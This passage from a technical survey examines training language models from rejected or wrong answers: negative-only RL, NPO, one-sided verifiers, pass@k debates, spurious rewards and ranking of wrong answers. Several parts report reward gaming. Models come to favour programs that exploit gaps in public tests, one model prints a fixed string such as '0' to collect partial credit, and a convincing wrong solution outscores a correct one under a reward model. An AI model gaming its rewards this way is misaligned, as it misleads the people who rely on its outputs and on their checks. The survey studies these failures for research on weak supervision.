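Negative-only training worked less well on other models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared negative-only and positive-only training with DAPO, a method that learns from both right and wrong answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, negative-only training raised the reward less than DAPO did but reached a similar pass@32. It damaged the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, and the damage grew as training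 continued. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Positive-only training led this same model to guess answers without working them out.

Tang and colleagues conclude that training needs both right and wrong answers. When they varied the balance on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, they got the best validation results by giving right answers half as much weight as wrong ones. Like Zhu and colleagues, they found that wrong answers can produce much of the improvement from training, but that a model trained on them alone may become unstable.

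### Why training can collapse

One cause of collapse is a loss with no lower limit. The simplest way to penalize an answer is to minimize the logarithm of its probability. This loss is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss long after the student has stopped giving the rejected answer. The unbiased estimator for complementary labels had the same weakness.

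Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIFT* that the derivative of this loss with respect to the probability p is proportional to 1/p, which goes to infinity as p approaches zero. The push on the answer's logit stays bounded. Changing the logit changes p at a rate of p(1 − p), so the push is 1/p × p(1 − p), or 1 − p. This approaches 1 as the answer disappears, so training pushes hardest on the answers the model is already least likely to give. The same weights produce all of the model's other text, so this continued pushing damages answers that nobody rejected.

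The clearest examples come from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the logarithmic penalty to a version of Llama 2 trained on all of TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of these authors, the model came closest to the desired result at the sixth training step and then deteriorated rapidly. Models trained this way tended to repeat words or write gibberish, and they lost unrelated abilities.

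Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the chosen answer. Dropping that term from the DPO loss, and rescaling, leaves:

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]^β)

As before, π is the rejected answer's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under the frozen copy. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the logarithmic penalty multiplied by a weight, 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β). The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two probabilities are equal, and shrinks as the rejected answer becomes less likely.

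The table compares how strongly three penalties push down the logit of a rejected answer that started with a probability of 0.5. The middle column is for a penalty equal to the probability itself, as in the worked example:

| Current probability | Logarithmic penalty | Penalty equal to the probability | NPO with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

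With a smaller β, the push from NPO weakens later, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes the logarithmic penalty. With β = 0.1, the push at a probability of 0.005 would still be 0.77. In a simplified mathematical model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the logarithmic penalty moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance keeps growing but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

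NPO worked best on TOFU when the model also kept training on the material it was supposed to remember. With suitable weights on the two objectives, the model could forget 50% to 90% of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled with 10%. When asked about the forgotten authors, the model wrote fluent sentences containing wrong facts. That is acceptable in unlearning, where the aim is to remove an answer. A supervisor who wants the truth needs more than a bounded penalty, which keeps the text readable without making the replacement answer correct.

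RIFT, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the penalty in the middle column for wrong answers and ordinary training for right ones. A right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0.2, so no wrong answer can change the loss by more than 0.2. They generated eight solutions to each of 3,000 MATH problems, trained three models and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

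| Model | No training | Right solutions only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 25.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 42.4% | 44.3% |

Including the wrong solutions added between 2 and 11 points, and the weakest model gained the most. That model also had the highest share of problems with both right and wrong solutions, 85% compared with 32% for Qwen3-1.7B. Liu and colleagues conclude that RIFT helps most when both kinds are present. The labels came from an answer key, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

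### What penalties do over a whole run

The worked example covers a single step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, asked whether penalties keep pushing a model towards the same answers throughout training. They recorded the finished model's answers to questions it had not trained on and called these the endpoints. They then calculated whether the penalties alone would have made the endpoints more or less likely at earlier stages of training, by multiplying the gradient for the penalties by the gradient for the endpoints. A positive product means the penalties were moving the model towards the endpoints.

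With NPO on TOFU, the product was positive at every stage they checked, for Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues call this stable target shaping, meaning that the penalties move the model as if toward a consistent set of answers, even though the training data contain none. Some agreement is unavoidable, because only the penalties move the model in negative-only training, so together they must lead to wherever it ends up. The endpoints are also just the model's final answers, which may be wrong.

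The pattern changed when training also rewarded good answers. In DPO, penalties moved the model towards its endpoints only late in training, and only for questions from a different data set. In PPO and GRPO, penalties moved the model away from its endpoints throughout training, while rewards moved it towards them. Wang and colleagues suggest that penalties in these methods keep the model exploring alternatives. If so, the success of ordinary reinforcement learning is little evidence that penalties alone can steer a model to the right answer.

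### A verifier that can reject but not confirm

The experiments described so far used an answer key or were not meant to produce right answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a supervisor who can only reject. Its verifiers can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails one public test has a bug, but a program that passes all of them may still fail on other inputs. In logic puzzles, the verifier checks whether an answer has the required format and uses only permitted values. In mathematics, a language model looks for errors in its own solutions.

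Xu and colleagues argue that rewarding every accepted answer would teach the model to exploit gaps in the tests. Their method, NOPO, therefore penalizes rejected answers with the NPO loss and gives accepted answers no reward. However, NPO was designed to suppress a fixed list of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new ones, and pushing it away from one set of failures may only lead it to another. The risk is greatest when every attempt at a question fails, because the penalties then don't indicate which answers should become more likely.

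NOPO deals with this by multiplying the penalties for each question by the share of the model's 16 answers that the verifier accepts. If 4 of the 16 pass, each of the other 12 receives a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, there is no penalty. The total penalty is greatest when half of the answers pass. GRPO also provides no training signal when every answer fails, because all the rewards then equal the average. Neither method can therefore train the model directly on questions for which it never produces an acceptable answer.

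The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The third column gives the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected before training, and the fourth gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

| Benchmark | Verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong | pass@16, no training | pass@16, GRPO | pass@16, NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 88% | 65% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
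| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 91% | 21% | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 89% | 24% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and value checks | 35% | 73% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 13% | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

NOPO had the highest pass@16 on all five benchmarks. After training on CodeContests, it averaged 29.5% on three other code benchmarks, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model. The smallest gain was on OlympiadBench, where the model had no outside help and missed most of its own errors. On that benchmark, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with the larger Qwen3-8B.

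The advantage largely disappears when the model has only one attempt. The figures for Qwen3-4B are:

| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 16 percentage points more of the CodeContests problems than the untrained model did. With one attempt, it gained only 2 points on CodeContests and lost slightly on LiveCodeBench. GRPO gained 12 points on CodeContests and 3 on LiveCodeBench, even though many of the answers it rewarded were wrong. NOPO therefore made the model more likely to write a right program at least once in many attempts, but hardly made its typical answer more accurate. This matters for a weak supervisor, who still has to pick out the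 right program. A fair comparison would also let the untrained model write several programs and submit one that passes the public tests.

Training still favors programs that exploit the tests, even when accepted answers earn no reward. A wrong program that always passes is never penalized, so it gains probability whenever rejected programs lose it. NOPO thus indirectly raises the probability of such programs, which GRPO raises directly. Similarly, in the theory of complementary labels, a wrong option that the supervisor never excludes can be indistinguishable from the right one.

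### Which wrong answers teach the most

Penalties would be particularly useful if a model could learn as much from a few wrong answers as from many right ones. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) compared learning from right and wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They trained one copy of a language model to imitate right answers and another to imitate wrong ones. To answer a question, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second, and chose the option with the highest score.

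This method trains a separate copy of the model to make wrong answers more probable, then subtracts the result. Because training never lowers a wrong answer's probability, the logarithmic penalty's lack of a lower limit is not a problem. But the combined model cannot easily write its own answers. The separate copy works much like a student trained on complementary labels, since the right option stands out because it does not look like a wrong answer.

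On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before fine-tuning and 66% after imitating 6,615 right answers. Adding the copy trained on an equal number of wrong answers raised the score to 81%. Most of the improvement came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that an extra wrong answer could be worth about ten times as much as an extra right one at this stage. The results were similar when they replaced the copy trained on right answers with the original model, so the method hardly needed right answers.

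A hundred wrong answers cannot contain much science, and Hamdan and Yuret conclude that training on them brings out knowledge the model already had. The tenfold figure may not apply outside multiple-choice tests, whose options come from a limited and fairly uniform source. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 83% to 96%. A language model wrote the wrong continuations, so Mistral-7B may partly have learned to recognize machine-written text. Hamdan and Yuret also used the answer keys to select the wrong answers.

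They found that plausible errors, the wrong options from the same question, improved accuracy more than answers to other science questions, which worked better than text from an unrelated test. Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, above the 66% from right answers alone. The copy trained on right answers had barely reduced the likelihood it gave to plausible wrong options, and the copy trained on wrong answers made up for this weakness.

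Wrong answers to harder questions are often partly right. A long solution may contain many correct steps, or a mistake that the model later corrects. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate 19,000 long solutions that all ended in wrong answers. The model scored 42% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 10% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Imitating the same number of solutions with right answers gave 53%. The wrong solutions evidently contained much that was worth learning, and a penalty on every token discourages the useful parts along with the mistakes.

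Yang and colleagues therefore split wrong solutions into steps and had two other models judge each one. If both judged a step correct, training penalized the step less or even rewarded it. This makes better use of each wrong solution but requires a supervisor who can identify where the solution went wrong, which is harder than rejecting its final answer.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, produced plausible errors deliberately. They trained a model to write solutions that look sound but reach a wrong answer, rewarding it for good format, convincing reasoning and an incorrect result. They then used DPO to train other models on preference pairs, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and a convincing wrong one as the rejected answer. These models had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy over seven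 benchmarks:

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with the usual wrong solutions | Then DPO with convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.5% | 24.0% | 24.8% |

The gains over reinforcement learning alone were about half a point or less. The usual wrong solutions had a clearer effect, making all three models worse. Di and colleagues argue that these errors are too easy to distinguish from correct work for models to learn anything useful from them at this stage.

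A weak supervisor is likely to reject many obvious errors but few convincing ones, which are more instructive but harder to recognize. Di and colleagues trained a reward model that could usually tell right solutions from wrong ones. In one of their examples, it scored an ordinary wrong solution −3.13, a correct solution 3.21 and a convincing wrong solution 3.34. A supervisor who relied on those scores would have rejected the ordinary wrong solution but preferred the convincing one to the correct solution.

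## What the student must already know

A student can answer wrongly because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability but does not use it. There is a simple argument that rejections mostly elicit abilities the student already has and rarely teach new ones.

Rejections carry little information. Even if a student put 90% of its probability on each answer the supervisor rejected, 300 rejections would provide only about 1,000 bits, as much as 125 characters of uncompressed text. That is far too little to explain a branch of mathematics, so a model that improves across a whole subject after 300 rejections must already have known most of it. Mallen and Belrose (2024) found something similar with ordinary labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. Ten labels were enough to bring GPT-4o-mini to 92% on yes-or-no questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic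 knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, did not reliably reach 92% with 1,024 labels.

The second premise is that when an answer is rejected, the probability it loses goes mainly to answers the model already favours, as in the worked example of a single penalty. The third is that training never reaches an answer that starts with zero probability.

The argument does not cover every student. The image classifiers could not recognize any class before training, yet they learned ten classes from 50,000 labels that each ruled out one class. Those labels carried up to 7,600 bits of information, and with only ten options, the right one always had some probability. Rejection can therefore teach a student something new when there are few possible answers and many labels. Language models usually have many possible answers and get few labels per question.

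### A right answer in tenth place

Suppose a model gives its ten favourite answers to a question probabilities of 30%, 20%, 14%, 10%, 7%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The tenth answer is right, and the remaining 4% is spread thinly over many others. The supervisor rejects the model's top answer each time. In the best case, each rejected answer disappears for good and the others share its probability in proportion:

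| Wrong answers removed | Top answer | Its probability | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | Wrong | 28% | 3% |
| 6 | Wrong | 29% | 7% |
| 8 | Wrong | 29% | 14% |
| 9 | Right | 20% | 20% |

The model's best guess becomes right only after the ninth correct rejection. If the supervisor mistakes the second answer for a good one and rejects only the other eight wrong answers, the second answer ends up with a probability of 80% and the right one with 4%.

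The nine rejections raised the right answer's probability twentyfold, a gain of 4.3 bits. If there were a million possible answers, pretraining had already provided 13.3 bits by raising the right answer's probability from one in a million to 1%. If pretraining had ranked the right answer thousandth, the supervisor would have needed 999 rejections to reach it.

### The zero-probability barrier

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a formal version of the third premise. They treat reinforcement learning with GRPO as a continuous flow of probability between right and wrong answers. If the verifier makes no mistakes and the model answers a question correctly with probability a, then a grows at the rate

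η · [a(1 − a)]^(3/2)

where η is the step size. When a is zero, so is the rate, and the model stays at zero however long training lasts. From any other starting point, a eventually approaches one, but a low start costs time. Solving the equation shows that a model starting at 1% needs about 20/η units of time to reach 50%. It needs 200/η from 0.01% and 2,000/η from one in a million.

A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the barrier is that right answers may be too rare to appear in the samples. If a model is right 1% of the time and attempts each question eight times, about 8% of these groups of eight will contain a right answer. If it is right 0.01% of the time, only 0.08% will. The model learns almost nothing from the other groups, whether developers use GRPO or negative-only training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related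 result, that in the worst case any algorithm that learns only from final rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model, which is the model after pretraining alone.

### The dispute over pass@k

If reinforcement learning only elicits, it should make right answers more frequent without adding to the problems a model can solve in many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The trained models won at one attempt, but the originals caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition problems with an answer key:

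| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME competition, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those and four more.

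AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model could guess some correctly by luck in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it got right. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution had a valid derivation. The pattern also held for code, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests.

Several later experiments found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, but the untrained version solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but left pass@256 at about 61%.

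They then let the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This changed 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The word contains no mathematics, so that part of the gain must be elicitation. The later substitutions are harder to classify. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%, so the trained model had learned something about where to stop and check.

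### Longer training and other replies

The developers of ProRL, an unusually long reinforcement-learning run, reported in 2025 that it had extended the range of problems their model could solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models, including ProRL's successor, ProRL v2, with the models they started from. Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished eight attempts, all wrong, and subtracted problems that only the starting model had solved. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as newly solved after more attempts and a closer reading.

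Longer training barely correlated with solving more new problems. On physics, ProRL v2's gain at its training limit came from finishing its answers within the permitted length. But the result depends on which problems count as unsolved by the starting model. If they include problems where that model ran out of space on some attempts, ProRL v2's net gain in new problems is 6.7 points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a result more favourable to long runs. After training seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even when the grading ignored formatting.

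Clearer exceptions come from tasks other than short mathematics problems. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. On a set of 300 problems, with up to 256 attempts at each, it solved 33 that its starting model could not and failed only one that the starting model could solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that when models use tools, the trained model's lead over its starting model widens as attempts increase. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent whose best result in two attempts beat its starting model's best in 16, although 16 attempts are too few to show what the starting model could never do. These agents combine many steps, and a model may be able to do each step without ever having put them together.

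Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested that possibility with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Qu taught small models each operation separately, then used GRPO to train them on problems that combine both. Some copies first saw 100 worked combinations:

| Model | Worked combinations | pass@64 before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@1 after GRPO |
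|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Without worked examples of combining operations, the two Qwen models performed each operation almost perfectly but never combined them, and GRPO did not teach them to. Gemma did learn to combine them, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before GRPO began, which was enough for GRPO to work. Training can thus build a skill the model almost never showed, provided the model occasionally solves some of the training problems.

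How the starting model was trained also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 when it followed supervised fine-tuning, and raised both when it was applied directly to a partly pretrained model.

A model that never succeeds needs another kind of help, such as worked solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems at the edge of what a model could solve, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'. With reinforcement learning alone, it was 0.5 points below, though changes on individual tests ranged from −18 to +25 points, so it sometimes helped a good deal. But the reliable improvement came with worked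 solutions, which a supervisor who can only reject cannot write. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems a student could solve.

More detailed rewards are another option. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model produced a target film quotation about 0.5% of the time. Pass-or-fail rewards did not change that rate, but rewards for partial progress raised it to nearly 50%. A supervisor who can say which of two wrong answers is closer to correct could provide some of that detail.

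### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The effect of feedback is easy to confuse with the effect of training as such. To separate them, researchers can train a copy of the model in the same way on feedback that contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind the main negative-only results. The table shows how much its accuracy rose on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, including figures that Shao and colleagues gave in an early version:

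| Source of the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers, treated as right | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Correct format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

A coin toss passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its Youden's J is zero, and the model of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic change. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 0.10 can rise only to 0.12. The limit doesn't stop a token at 0.90 from rising, because 20% more would exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so common habits become more common. The language model they trained often reasoned by writing computer code without running it. The share of answers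 with such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and those answers were more often right.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports signs that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the wording 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The random-reward gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found gains for Qwen but little or no benefit for Llama. It also found that the usual chat format lowered Qwen's scores before training, so part of the gain may only have made up for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise criticize several papers of this kind for reporting starting scores that were too low.

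On any of these accounts, the random rewards taught no mathematics. They made an existing habit more frequent, brought out memorized answers or fixed the answer format. This complicates the negative-only result, where training on wrong solutions alone raised the same model's accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. Without a copy of the model trained on random rejections, we can't tell how much of that gain came from knowing which solutions were wrong. Subtracting the random-reward gain would be meaningless, because the two studies started from different scores and used different prompts. The later one-sided verifier experiments are less open to this doubt, since they used Qwen3-4B and also improved pass@512 on code, but they would benefit from the same control.

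### Elicitation without a supervisor

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed the supervisor. Their method, which Anthropic helped develop, has a pretrained model label its own training data:

1. It begins with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
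3. It repairs contradictions. For instance, two solutions to one problem cannot both be right if they end in different answers.
4. It keeps the new labels if the whole set has become more consistent and easier for the model to predict from the rest. Otherwise it usually discards them, and does so more strictly as the search goes on.

The developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. This worked as well as training on true labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions. It also matched training on true labels for guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, where the model reached 80% and people scored about 60%. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model for a chat assistant this way. It scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human preference data.

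In the blog experiment, a student outperformed its human supervisors by 20 points without any feedback from them. If the researchers had added a few hundred human rejections, they could easily have attributed the student's lead to them.

The method fails when the model cannot guess what the labels mean. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. It did no better than chance. A supervisor would have helped here, because the model could already find the word "sun" and a few rejected poems could have revealed the preference.

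A student model that has abilities it doesn't yet show can surpass its supervisor with very little feedback, which may only indicate which of those abilities to use. To measure how much the rejections themselves contributed, researchers would have to subtract any gain the student could have made from a better prompt, random rewards or training on its own labels.

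## Ranking wrong answers against each other

When every answer to a question is wrong, rejecting them all gives the model almost no guidance. This happens often. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a training run in which a model answered each question 16 times. All 16 answers were wrong for nearly 45% of questions early in training and for about 35% at the end. Under GRPO, the model learned nothing from those questions because every reward equalled the group's average.

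A supervisor who can rank wrong answers can still help. Suppose the shortest path through a network has length 5, and a model's four attempts have lengths 8, 11, 11 and 14. Pass-or-fail marking gives all four a reward of 0. If the reward is instead minus the length, the average is −11. Training then makes the path of length 8 more likely, because its reward is 3 above average, and the path of length 14 less likely, because its reward is 3 below.

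### A direction but no destination

A path of length 8 is better than one of length 11 whether the shortest path has length 5, 7 or 8. The comparison shows the student which direction is an improvement, but not what the right answer is. Training on it directly favors one wrong answer over another, so the right answer can gain probability only indirectly. The student may learn a habit that improved the better answer, such as checking alternative routes, and that habit may produce right answers on other networks. Under DPO, both answers in a pair often lose probability, and the right answer may gain some of it.

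A ranking also doesn't show whether the student has reached a correct answer. GRPO makes any answer that scores above its group's average more likely, even if it is wrong. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect in a model that learned to judge which of two solutions was correct. Right judgements earned a reward of 1 or 0.5, and wrong ones −1 or −2. In one group the average was −1.125, so a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 was above average and became more likely. In one early batch, 18% of the judgements were wrong but still became more likely.

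The remedy compares each reward with the group's average or with zero, whichever is higher. Every wrong judgement then loses probability, and the worst ones lose the most. The effect on accuracy was small. Models trained on code reached a pass@16 of 87.2% on code, compared with 87.8% for GRPO, and 90.1% on mathematics, compared with 88.8% for GRPO.

Garg and colleagues regard rewarding the better wrong answers as a flaw. The remedy requires a known threshold for correctness, which a ranking alone does not provide. But a student that sees only ranked wrong answers has nothing to learn from except which ones are better. Whether rewarding those is a flaw depends on whether they lead to right answers.

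### When less wrong is closer to right

On some tasks, a model can clearly outgrow a supervisor who only ranks wrong answers. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trained a model on one open problem at a time, using problems with a continuous score, such as the speed of a program for graphics chips. The model's solutions set new records on almost all of the problems, and some of its chip programs were up to twice as fast as the previous best. These problems had no hidden right answer to find, and every improvement in the score was progress.

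Path length is not always a reliable measure of how wrong a route is. In one network from *Varying Shades of Wrong*, by Yao and colleagues, the shortest route from node 0 to node 4 goes through node 3 and has length 4. A route through node 2 has length 5 but shares no link with the shortest route. A route through node 2 and then node 3 has length 6, but its last link is correct. Ranking by length therefore places the route with no correct links above the route with one.

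Programs show the same problem on a larger scale. A program that passes 84% of its tests seems closer to correct than one that passes 40%, so developers sometimes use the share of tests passed as the reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this with a reward only for passing every test. The table shows accuracy after GRPO, averaged over two code benchmarks:

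| Model | pass@1, all tests required | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all tests required | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The finer reward sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model but gave no reliable advantage by the end. To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which all 16 of the model's programs had failed, and had a stronger model sort the failures into programs with a fixable bug and programs with a wrong approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks, and in 116 of these the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 225 of the 392 tasks, training would have made some program with a wrong approach more likely and some fixable program less likely.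 These counts are approximate because they depend on a language model's judgement.

One task was to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. The program that passed 84% of the tests multiplied every cell together and then divided by each one. On large grids the product became so big that the program ran out of time, and no small repair would fix this. Another program passed fewer tests because of a logical error, but its method was workable.

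Some researchers think a better measure would solve the problem. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that simply counting passed tests misdirects training, and weights the tests by difficulty instead. Li and colleagues tried giving harder tests more weight, but pass@1 for the DeepSeek model was 40.4%, no better than with the all-or-nothing reward. Models can also exploit partial credit. In *Agnostics* (2025), a program earned 0.2 if it ran without crashing but gave a wrong output. The model learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and it ended up less accurate than a model trained with full credit only.

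Mathematical proofs are even harder to rank. One attempt may contain nine valid steps and a tenth that is false and cannot be repaired. Another may contain only the key idea of a correct proof, badly worked out. A rater who counts valid steps will wrongly prefer the first. The marking scheme in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives no points to a fundamentally flawed proof, and gives credit for partial progress only if the guidelines for that problem mention it. Whoever writes those guidelines has to know how the problem can be solved.

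Automatic graders have the same difficulty. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a model without a reference solution struggles to judge how far a proof has got, especially on problems the model has trouble solving itself. *RefGrader* (2025) finds it easier to decide whether a proof is correct than to assess progress in an incomplete one. Ranking failed proofs, unlike ranking paths, may therefore be harder for a supervisor than rejecting them.

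### Training on wrong answers only

*Varying Shades of Wrong* is the founding experiment on whether such rankings can train a language model. Besides shortest paths, three-blank puzzles and biographies, Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about common sense, for which another model's estimate of each option's plausibility served as the measure of wrongness. Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered every question ten times. Yao and colleagues removed the right answers, ranked the remaining ones in several ways and compared the rankings with their measures of wrongness:

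| How they ranked two wrong answers | Agreement with the measure |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 48.8% |
| Prefer the answer that the model gave more often | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o compares the two | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o compares them in both orders, keeping only consistent verdicts | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o scores each from 0 to 5, keeping the half of pairs with the widest gaps | 64.1% |
| The same scores, keeping only the tenth with the widest gaps | 70.9% |

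The best figure thus covers only the pairs that GPT-4o found easiest to separate. Even among these, it ranked poorly when both answers were very wrong. On the puzzles, it correctly preferred an answer with two right blanks to an answer with one 86.7% of the time, but preferred one right blank to none only 52.9% of the time. On a harder set of graph problems and chess puzzles, agreement for the widest gaps fell to 54.1%. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at ranking wrong answers to it, although GPT-4o ranked its own answers less well than it ranked those of weaker models. A supervisor who does badly on a task may therefore also rank wrong answers to it poorly.

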